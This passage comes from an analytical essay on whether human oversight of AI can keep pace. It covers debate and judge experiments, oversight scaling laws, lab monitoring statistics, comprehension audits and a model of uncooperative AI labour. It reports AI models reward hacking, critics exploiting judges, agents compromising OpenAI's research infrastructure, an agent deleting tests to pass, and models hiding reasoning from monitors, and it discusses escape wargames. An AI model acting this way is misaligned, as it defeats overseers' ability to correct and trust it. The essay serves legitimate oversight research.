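The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition was met in the last two pairings. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent after seeing a critic's claims. This drop looks much like automation bias in people.

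Debate helped even when the capability gap was wide. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, yet with debate it became much better at recognising other models' mistakes. The theory predicts this if checking an answer is easier than finding one. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the pairings with the widest gaps were also the only ones given logic puzzles.

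Oversight of this kind may also require few resources. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people recruited online. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, each with one true and one false statement, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing statements. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

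Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. In another version, participants read a debate and then answered a question on a related subtopic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

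The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in all, so each comparison rests on far fewer. The main result is consistent with 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) afterwards. The later score is clearly better than the earlier one, but with a group of that size it isn't clearly better than guessing.

When the researchers pooled several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Individual judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right three-quarters of the time, but people were that confident in only about 28 per cent of their judgements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also studied people with opposing beliefs, using 121 claims about COVID-19. It found smaller gains from debate than Carro and colleagues did, though its participants started from higher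 accuracy.

Carro's participants didn't know which statement the AI system would have chosen. A real overseer usually knows what the system has claimed, and may then notice mainly the evidence that supports it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies, with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

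In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with an early ChatGPT model. They ended up 71 per cent accurate and would have done better by always accepting the model's answers. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

In the second study, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't. Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned a bonus for every right answer. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers scored 73 per cent, so the AI's advice added almost nothing to what people could find out for themselves.

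Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people knowing some answers the AI didn't. They could give those answers themselves and accept the AI's answers to the other questions. This part of the advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more, even if people stay just as good at checking the AI's answers.

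### AI models as judges

AI judges could handle far more cases than people can, but debate has had mixed effects on their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The accuracy of most other models didn't change significantly unless the researchers had first instructed them to hold particular beliefs. The larger models had probably learned many of the answers in training, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

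Panels of seven judges were also no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, an outnumbered judge who was right gave up the correct answer in 25.8 per cent of cases, while an outnumbered judge who was wrong adopted it in only 17.7 per cent. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Some of the benefit may have come from the different personas assigned to those judges, but the results fit the earlier worry that copies of a model share blind spots.

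Jiang and colleagues compared debate with their cooperative method, disagreement resolution, on 620 expert-level questions. They chose questions that exactly one of two AI advisers had answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent opinions | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
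| Stronger adviser, with no judge | 64.6% |

Picking an adviser at random would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so these judges learned nothing useful from the debates about whom to believe. The cooperative method did better, but the judge contributed little. The advisers nearly always reached agreement, and in the cases the researchers examined, the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. This is evidence that honest AI models can improve each other's answers, rather than that a weak judge can oversee them. With more capable judges, debate did about three points better than cooperation.

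### Training a model against its judge

Those experiments used debate only to check finished answers. Developers also want to use it in training, where a model can learn from thousands of verdicts which answers a judge will accept. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them instead of learning to answer correctly, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge approved more and more of its answers. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7 per cent, and accuracy stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers available reached 77.3 per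 cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

The stability matters more than the two extra points because, in real work without known answers, a developer couldn't see accuracy start to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. Its verdicts became unreliable sooner, but giving it more assistance, by letting the model reply to the critic, brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debates with the normal judge.

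However, without a strict word limit, the critic soon learned to win almost every debate, although most of the answers it attacked were probably right. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic still learned to exploit the judge. Developers who add a critic therefore have to make sure that it is honest too.

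### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked directly at what happens as the capability gap widens. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *E*(overseer) and the system it checks has rating *E*(system), the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / [1 + 10^((*E*(system) − *E*(overseer))/400)]

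Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven.

Each model has a general rating, *g*, taken from a website where people compare chatbots. It also has two ratings for each oversight game, one as overseer and one as the system trying to get past the overseer. Engels and colleagues assume that a game rating depends on general ability like this:

- below a level *g*₁, the model is too weak to play well, and its game rating stays at *E*₁;
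- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, the rating is *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), a straight line with slope α;
- above *g*₂, the model has nothing left to learn, and the rating stays at *E*₂.

They first tested this on a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding one to four and try to reach 21 first. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages. The researchers then used up to 14 models in four games:

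- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster.
- In debate, the overseer is the judge, who can't see the source text. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, better judges won more often, while better debaters were no harder to judge.
- In backdoor code, the overseer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. Here the model hiding the fault improved faster. More capable models produced more working faults, but each working fault was no harder to detect.
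- In wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company in a role-play that a third model narrates. Better overseers stopped it more often, while better escapers did no better.

In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more. Recchia and colleagues object that the debate questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so a more capable judge might have known more of the answers. That advantage would not help with questions beyond the judge's knowledge.

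### Chains of overseers

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is Δ points above the first overseer in general ability and *D* points above it in the game, and that both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. With *n* equal steps, the chance of success is

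*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D* − Δ + Δ/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*)

Take a general gap of 400 points and no gap in the game:

*P*(1) = 1/(1 + 10^0) = 50%

*P*(2) = [1/(1 + 10^(−0.5))]² = 0.760² ≈ 57.7%

*P*(4) = [1/(1 + 10^(−0.75))]⁴ = 0.849⁴ ≈ 52.0%

Each step is safer when it is shorter, but shorter steps make a longer chain, which has more chances to fail. Two steps are best in this example. The example favours the overseer, because a system with 400 points more general ability is no better at the game. A chain can't make up for a game that gives the overseer no advantage. If the system were also 400 points ahead in the game, one step would succeed 9.1 per cent of the time and two steps only 5.8 per cent.

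The effect of a growing gap depends on whether the overseer or the system improves faster at the game as general ability rises. The next table assumes that the overseer starts the chain with a 400-point lead in the game over a system of equal general ability, and that each step covers 200 points of general ability. The faster side gains 1.5 game points for each point of general ability, while the other side gains one. These slopes are invented.

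| General gap | Overseer improves faster | Both improve equally | Overseen system improves faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64.5% | 57.7% | 32.0% |
| 800 | 55.5% | 33.3% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 0.04% |

The same formula can therefore produce stability, steady decline or collapse. In the first case, the overseer's lead keeps growing, so later steps rarely fail and the chance of success levels off at about 52 per cent. In the second, every further 400 points multiplies the chance of success by 0.577. In the third, the overseer's lead disappears and oversight soon fails almost every time.

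Using the lines they had fitted to their four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable success at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result of 51.7 per cent in debate amounts to almost no oversight, because a judge who guesses scores 50 per cent. It is not directly comparable with the much lower results in the other games, which random players almost never win. In Mafia and wargames, the overseers improved faster but started from too weak a position.

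The estimates fall further for wider gaps. Nobody ran the chains, however, so these figures are only calculations. The tested models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a 400-point gap always involves at least one model outside that range. The calculation also treats each step as independent, so the real chance of success could be lower if an early overseer missed a hidden fault that made the next overseer unreliable.

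### A half-life for control

Engels and colleagues also ask how long control would last if people had to pass such a test repeatedly. If each test has a probability *p* of permanently losing control, and one takes place every τ years, the chance of still having control after *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

The half-life is the time until this chance falls to 50 per cent:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*)

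With a 5 per cent risk every six months, the half-life is 13.5 six-month periods, or about 6.8 years. With a 1 per cent risk, it is about 34 years. If the 5 per cent risk arose only once a year, the half-life would double to 13.5 years, so introducing new systems more slowly could matter as much as better oversight.

The formula assumes a constant risk, as does the arithmetic behind Yampolskiy's claim that every security system eventually fails. If the risk started at 5 per cent and doubled with every new system, the chance of keeping control would fall below half within two years. The game results don't give a value for *p* either, because losing one of these games is very different from permanently losing control. An overseer who misses a fault in a program may still be able to remove it a week later.

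### Collapse, decline or stability?

On balance, these experiments suggest that assisted oversight gets worse as the gap widens, but at very different rates for different tasks. Weak judges did no better than chance in Jiang and colleagues' debates, and a weaker judge became unreliable sooner in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. The estimates for chains of overseers also decline. But gains were large at the widest gaps in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, and an extra round of debate partly made up for the weaker judge in Kenton and colleagues' runs.

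Assistance sometimes worked across wide gaps, so the evidence doesn't show the general collapse that the no-rescue premise requires. It doesn't show that oversight stays reliable either, because most of the experiments compare a few models at one moment, and differences between their tasks could easily hide a trend. The models Engels and colleagues tested are also far behind the best systems of late 2026.

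### How close the tests are to real oversight

In some ways, the tests are harder than real oversight. The judge usually gets one chance to decide and has no other way to limit the damage, whereas a company can restrict what an AI system may do, ask for more evidence or delay an action. Many participants also had no experience of the subject, while a hospital or software company would choose reviewers who knew the work.

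In other ways, the tests are too easy. A mathematics problem has an answer that researchers can look up, while a business plan or a research proposal may not. Most of the dishonest models were also told to argue for a false answer or play an opponent. A system with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently, and might recognise a test.

Errors were also unrealistically common in these experiments. Often a quarter to a half of the answers were wrong, which can make a judge's rejections look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a judge rejects 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, nine out of ten rejections are justified. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, as with the insurer's seriously harmful payments, fewer than one in 100 of the same judge's rejections is justified.

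## Human oversight inside AI companies

AI companies search for rare failures in far more AI-written work than their staff could read, and they use some of that work to build their next models. A flaw that gets into a new model may be impossible to detect afterwards, and removing it can mean retraining the model. If human control fails because AI output grows too fast, it will probably fail first inside these companies.

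### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield. At Anthropic, the share was above 80 per cent by May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it instantly, the job takes two hours instead of ten, and only faster review can shorten it further.

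The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of who is in charge, since a programmer can dictate every detail to an AI model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. But these results depend on Claude's own grading, because Anthropic had Claude study how people and AI carried out about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, and had a separate Claude model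 rate the level of AI involvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, measures how often AI agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
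| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, estimates that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. A researcher who did nothing but check agents would therefore have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Agents can produce far more in an hour than a person can, so 19 minutes may be too little, though it might be enough to check an hour of work done at human speed.

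The models themselves are also improving faster. METR, an outside evaluation group, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster.

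### What people still decide

OpenAI says that its people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's view that humans are "still central to AI development". The company's figures partly support this. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents successfully completed. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote.

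In July 2026, OpenAI also temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and added restrictions before resuming. These interventions are the strongest evidence in these reports that human control is more than nominal, although people acted only after the breach.

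Such restrictions may also hold a company back less than the competition premise suggests. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity for other models. The company could limit its riskiest work and keep most of its machines in use, but this also meant that the restriction did little to slow its research as a whole.

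People can keep all these decisions and still depend on AI for the information behind them. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by AI models. He hardly looks at raw code any more. A manager who knows an experiment only through an AI summary can cancel it, but may have no way of knowing that they should.

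This is one researcher's impression, but companies are also planning for less human involvement. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a list of the steps organisations take in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third. At that step, automated checks review the work and people deal only with exceptions. At the fourth, which Cherny says Anthropic is pushing towards, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

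This process would end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### Human review in open-source projects

The companies don't publish how closely their staff read AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues instead studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added to a program.

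By spring 2026, at least 17 per cent of proposed changes showed traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave no trace. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 per cent more code than in early 2024.

Most changes still had a human reviewer. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without detected AI use, roughly the same as before. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the share reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 per cent by 2026, or to about 40 per cent in a fixed set of active projects.

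The depth of review changed more. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for other changes.

Reviewers' total output seems to have stayed about the same. Contributors with detected AI use submitted 3.02 times as much code as in early 2024, and 3.02 × 0.36 is about 1.1. For contributors without detected AI use, 2.32 × 0.46 is also about 1.1. This estimate is rough because the contributors and the commented changes are not exactly the same groups. But it suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before and spread them over two to three times as much code, as the fixed-capacity premise would predict.

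Comments per line could fall even if people read the code as carefully as before. AI tools may fix small mistakes before a person sees the code, and they may add many routine lines that need no comment. The study also counted automatically generated files. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" and acknowledge that open-source projects differ from the companies' own research.

### Does volume or difficulty come first?

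Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Most research on scalable oversight prepares for the second problem. They also found no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though a company could be using one without disclosing it. Companies do use AI to review AI, but this usually means a model that flags suspicious work, without the opposing debater or formal guarantees described in debate theory.

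If the volume of work becomes a problem before its difficulty does, the case for human oversight holds up fairly well, because an expert with enough time could still understand any one piece of work, and random sampling can reveal widespread failures however much work there is. But the open-source study did not measure how difficult the code was, so it can't show which problem comes first.

Difficulty could still become the bigger problem, particularly if AI models show less of their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, so an overseer can read more than the final result. Suppose an agent has to make a slow set of software tests run faster. If it writes that deleting the slowest test would be easiest, a monitor can catch the plan before the agent acts. Without that note, the monitor sees only one deletion among hundreds of edits and can't tell it from tidying up.

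A model might also learn to control what its written reasoning shows. Hiring more reviewers would solve neither problem, because the reasoning they read would no longer show the model's plan.

In its September report, OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If so, companies may weaken their own oversight by improving their models. That gives some support to a pacing proposal that Kaplan discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would set limits on its models' capability and not cross them until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

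### What automated review catches

Anthropic runs one automated monitor that checks agents' actions before they happen and another that reads the records afterwards. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 the first monitor covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked over 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a person.

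People therefore see one flagged transcript in 2,000. Reading them all would take about 200 full-time staff if each transcript took five minutes, or 2,500 if each took an hour. A company of Anthropic's size could afford 200, but 2,500 would be a serious burden, so the limit on human review is partly budgetary. The published counts don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, or how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

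Accuracy figures do exist for a related task, spotting people who misuse Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. It records whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Since June it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

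These assessments improve as the models do, contrary to the no-rescue premise. But the method is meant to find dangerous users, whom Claude has no obvious reason to protect. A model hiding its own misconduct could leave it out of the assessment. The comparison with a stronger classifier also can't reveal harm that both miss.

Automated monitoring can also have simpler weaknesses. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company then widened its coverage.

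### How much do people need to understand?

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin et al., 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, a level of understanding below which human oversight exists in name only. Someone above the threshold might be able to say what a change to a training program is supposed to do, how it could fail and what would show that it had failed, while someone below it could approve the change only by trusting a summary.

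People who hand work over to AI may lose the skill to check it, so a company could cross this threshold without noticing. Lin and co-authors therefore suggest periodically testing people's understanding without AI help, and having institutions take corrective action when that understanding falls short.

Nobody has shown that understanding drops off at one sharp threshold. It probably declines gradually, and how much people need depends on the task. Switching off a misbehaving system takes less understanding than finding its fault. A company would have to choose a standard for each kind of decision. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal lacks guidance on how to apply it to frontier AI development.

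Their own proposal is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team. They then call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, giving them too little notice to learn what they should already know. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

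At least one person has to be able to answer for each important aspect of the work. The team needs to have a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and how the work was done, and to know the results well. The test doesn't require anyone to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows. This is fair, but it leaves out the part that people understand least.

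A team fails if it has one critical gap or a general pattern of poor understanding in an important area. The company would then have to pause that work and the release of anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows it has closed the gap. Repeated failures would suspend a whole unit's right to release systems and force it to withdraw affected ones. Individuals would face no punishment, because fear of blame would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

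In an invented example, a team has built a tool that tests many versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. An auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, and the team leader answers that the tool excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be ranked first. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though human reviewers had approved every change to the tool. In a second example, an engineer can't say what caused a strange result but can explain the possible causes and why the team went ahead. That team passes, although the auditors criticise its reasoning.

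Auditing every piece of work would be impractical, so Bodkin and colleagues rely partly on random selection. If 25 per cent of all work would fail, the chance that 17 random audits include at least one failure is

1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992

or just over 99 per cent. Sixteen audits would fall very slightly short of 99 per cent. As with any sample, this assumes that the auditors recognise a failure when they meet one.

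A company where a quarter of the work fails is in serious trouble, however, and smaller problems take more audits to find. If 5 per cent of the work failed, auditors would need 90 audits for the same 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. They would therefore also look for warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers comment less often.

Comprehension audits would take modest effort. A trial with 22 audits would last about three months and require around 1,000 hours of work from the auditors and 150 from the company's staff, not counting the time to bring auditors in and give them access. Pausing a release would be a much greater burden, and a company in a close race might weaken the standard to avoid a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what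 employees understand. Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier company yet. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as an early warning and a brake that would not make automated research safe by itself.

### A safety case that relied on ordinary oversight

Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled people. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not good enough at both.

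The first step depends on human oversight. DeepMind argues that companies' default oversight of their staff has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. By this reasoning, an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to cause such harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers regard this premise as an intuitive analogy and found no formal threat modelling, case studies or data behind it. They give two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than 460 million dollars.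 Neither disaster required stealth, because ordinary controls let a bad change through.

The CrowdStrike case is the better example, because Knight Capital lost less than half a billion dollars. The reviewers' own definition of severe harm is losses above a billion dollars, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also answer that both cases were accidents, whereas its safety case is about deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could make a harmful change look like an accident, and these cases show that a single change can be enough to cause major damage.

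The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, though they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on the model's release. They warn that relying too much on AI could gradually weaken a company's defences, which a later model might exploit. They also want the safety case to state what model behaviour would make it invalid. Specifying the human oversight it assumes would also make sense, because "default oversight" provides less protection if people read AI-written changes less closely than they once read each other's.

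## Measurements that would tell the two views apart

Both views of human control are hard to prove wrong. Supporters of the collapse claim can say that oversight works today only because AI is not complex enough yet, and defenders of oversight can blame any failure on bad design. To test either view, researchers need quantities they can measure over several generations of AI and a prediction of how those quantities will change.

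In 2026 the research group EleutherAI offered a mathematical model for this purpose. It divides the work AI systems do in building their successors into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work, which makes this harder. Each kind tends to lead to more of the same, because new systems resemble the ones that helped build them. One system can do both kinds. If it misbehaves on 5 per cent of its tasks, 5 per cent of its work is uncooperative.

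Uncooperative work can also start by accident. A well-meaning agent might write a training task that rewards the next model for hiding its errors. EleutherAI calls this leakage. Leakage goes in only one direction, since carelessness is unlikely to make a system more cooperative.

### The equations

Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *c* = 1 − *u* the cooperative share, and *h* the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Then

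change in *u* = γ × (new uncooperative work / all new work − *u*)

new uncooperative work = (1 − *O*) × [*k*(*c* + *h*) + *ru*]

Here *k* is the leakage rate, *r* is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and *O* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. In the first equation, *u* moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new work at a speed set by γ. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years, so the speed of AI progress does not change the outcome.

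The fraction *O* depends on three totals: *b* for misbehaviour that developers have found but not fixed, *s* for what they have fixed, and *e* for what they can't see:

*O* = *s* / (*b* + *s* + *e*)

People and cooperative AI find misbehaviour, which adds to *b*, and fixing it moves it from *b* to *s*. Two things add to *e*: automation brings new kinds of failure that nobody yet knows how to look for, and uncooperative AI develops ways to evade monitors. In symbols,

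newly found misbehaviour = *M*(*c* + *h*)

newly hidden misbehaviour = *N* × all new work + 2*Mu*

where *M* is the productivity of monitoring and *N* is how much each unit of new automation adds to what is hard to observe. The 2 is EleutherAI's guess that uncooperative AI will put more effort into evasion than cooperative AI puts into monitoring. All three totals are relative to the amount of AI labour, so each shrinks unless something keeps adding to it as automation grows.

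Several premises of the collapse argument can be expressed in these equations. Human labour is fixed, so *h* falls towards zero as AI labour grows. If AI couldn't help with monitoring, as the no-rescue premise holds, newly found misbehaviour would be reduced to *Mh*, and *O* would fall towards zero too. *O* would also fall towards zero if *N* kept rising because AI became harder to observe more quickly than anyone learned to observe it.

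### A simplified case

A simpler version shows how much depends on *O*. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that both kinds of work reproduce equally well (*r* = 1), that people do none of the work (*h* = 0), that fixing misbehaviour turns it into useful work instead of destroying it, and that *O* never changes. The uncooperative share then settles where

*u* = (1 − *O*)[*k*(1 − *u*) + *u*]

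and solving for *u* gives

*u* = (1 − *O*)*k* / [1 − (1 − *O*)(1 − *k*)]

This example uses a leakage rate of 5 per cent and an *O* of 0.2, and starts with 5 uncooperative units of work out of 100. In the first round, leakage turns 4.75 of the 95 cooperative units uncooperative, which makes 9.75 uncooperative units. Fixing removes a fifth of them and leaves 7.8. The next round ends with 9.9. The number of uncooperative units rises more and more slowly and levels off at about 16.7, where leakage adds about 4.2 units per round and fixing removes the same number.

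| Fraction found and fixed (*O*) | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0 | 100% |

Partial control can therefore be stable even if most misbehaviour goes unfixed. An *O* of about 0.31 is enough to hold the uncooperative share at 10 per cent. But if *O* falls to zero, no misbehaviour is fixed, and the cooperative share halves about every 14 rounds. Control lasts only if finding and fixing misbehaviour keeps pace with the growth of AI.

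### The full model's results

EleutherAI estimates that about 5 per cent of AI labour is uncooperative today, that developers observe half of this and have fixed 28 per cent, and that leakage is about 6.2 per cent. With these central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent. The group treats anything above 10 per cent as high-risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. With the same leakage and an *O* of 0.28, the simplified formula would give only 14 per cent. The full result is higher mainly because evasion increases with the amount of uncooperative AI, which lowers *O* to about 0.19.

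Any one of four changes would keep the share below 10 per cent: halving leakage, making uncooperative work reproduce about 30 per cent less effectively, tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8 per cent, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover by uncooperative AI. When EleutherAI varied seven uncertain quantities at random, the share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of the simulated futures.

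Failure in the model is gradual, with no single handover and no abrupt change when AI overtakes people. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much as people do, and takes more than five years to pass 20 per cent. Failure is gradual partly because the model keeps leakage and the other rates constant. EleutherAI acknowledges that a sudden jump in leakage would cause sudden failure, but expects monitoring to detect the jump because new uncooperative systems would need time to develop ways to hide.

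The model's inputs are much weaker than its equations. It treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most of it isn't today. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5 per cent. Letting leakage and reproduction vary over time reduces the proportion of safe futures from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent. The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is above 10 per cent, because developers might then divert resources to safety or uncooperative AI might openly resist them. The central result is therefore better read as a share above 10 per cent than as a forecast of 25 per cent.

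The most important assumption for the collapse claim is that *N* is constant. EleutherAI assumes, without direct evidence, that monitoring currently keeps pace with the growth of what is hard to observe. The central case therefore leaves out the possibility that AI gets steadily harder to observe, which is what the two sides disagree about. The model can't settle the dispute, but it shows the need to measure whether *N* stays constant.

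### Rival predictions

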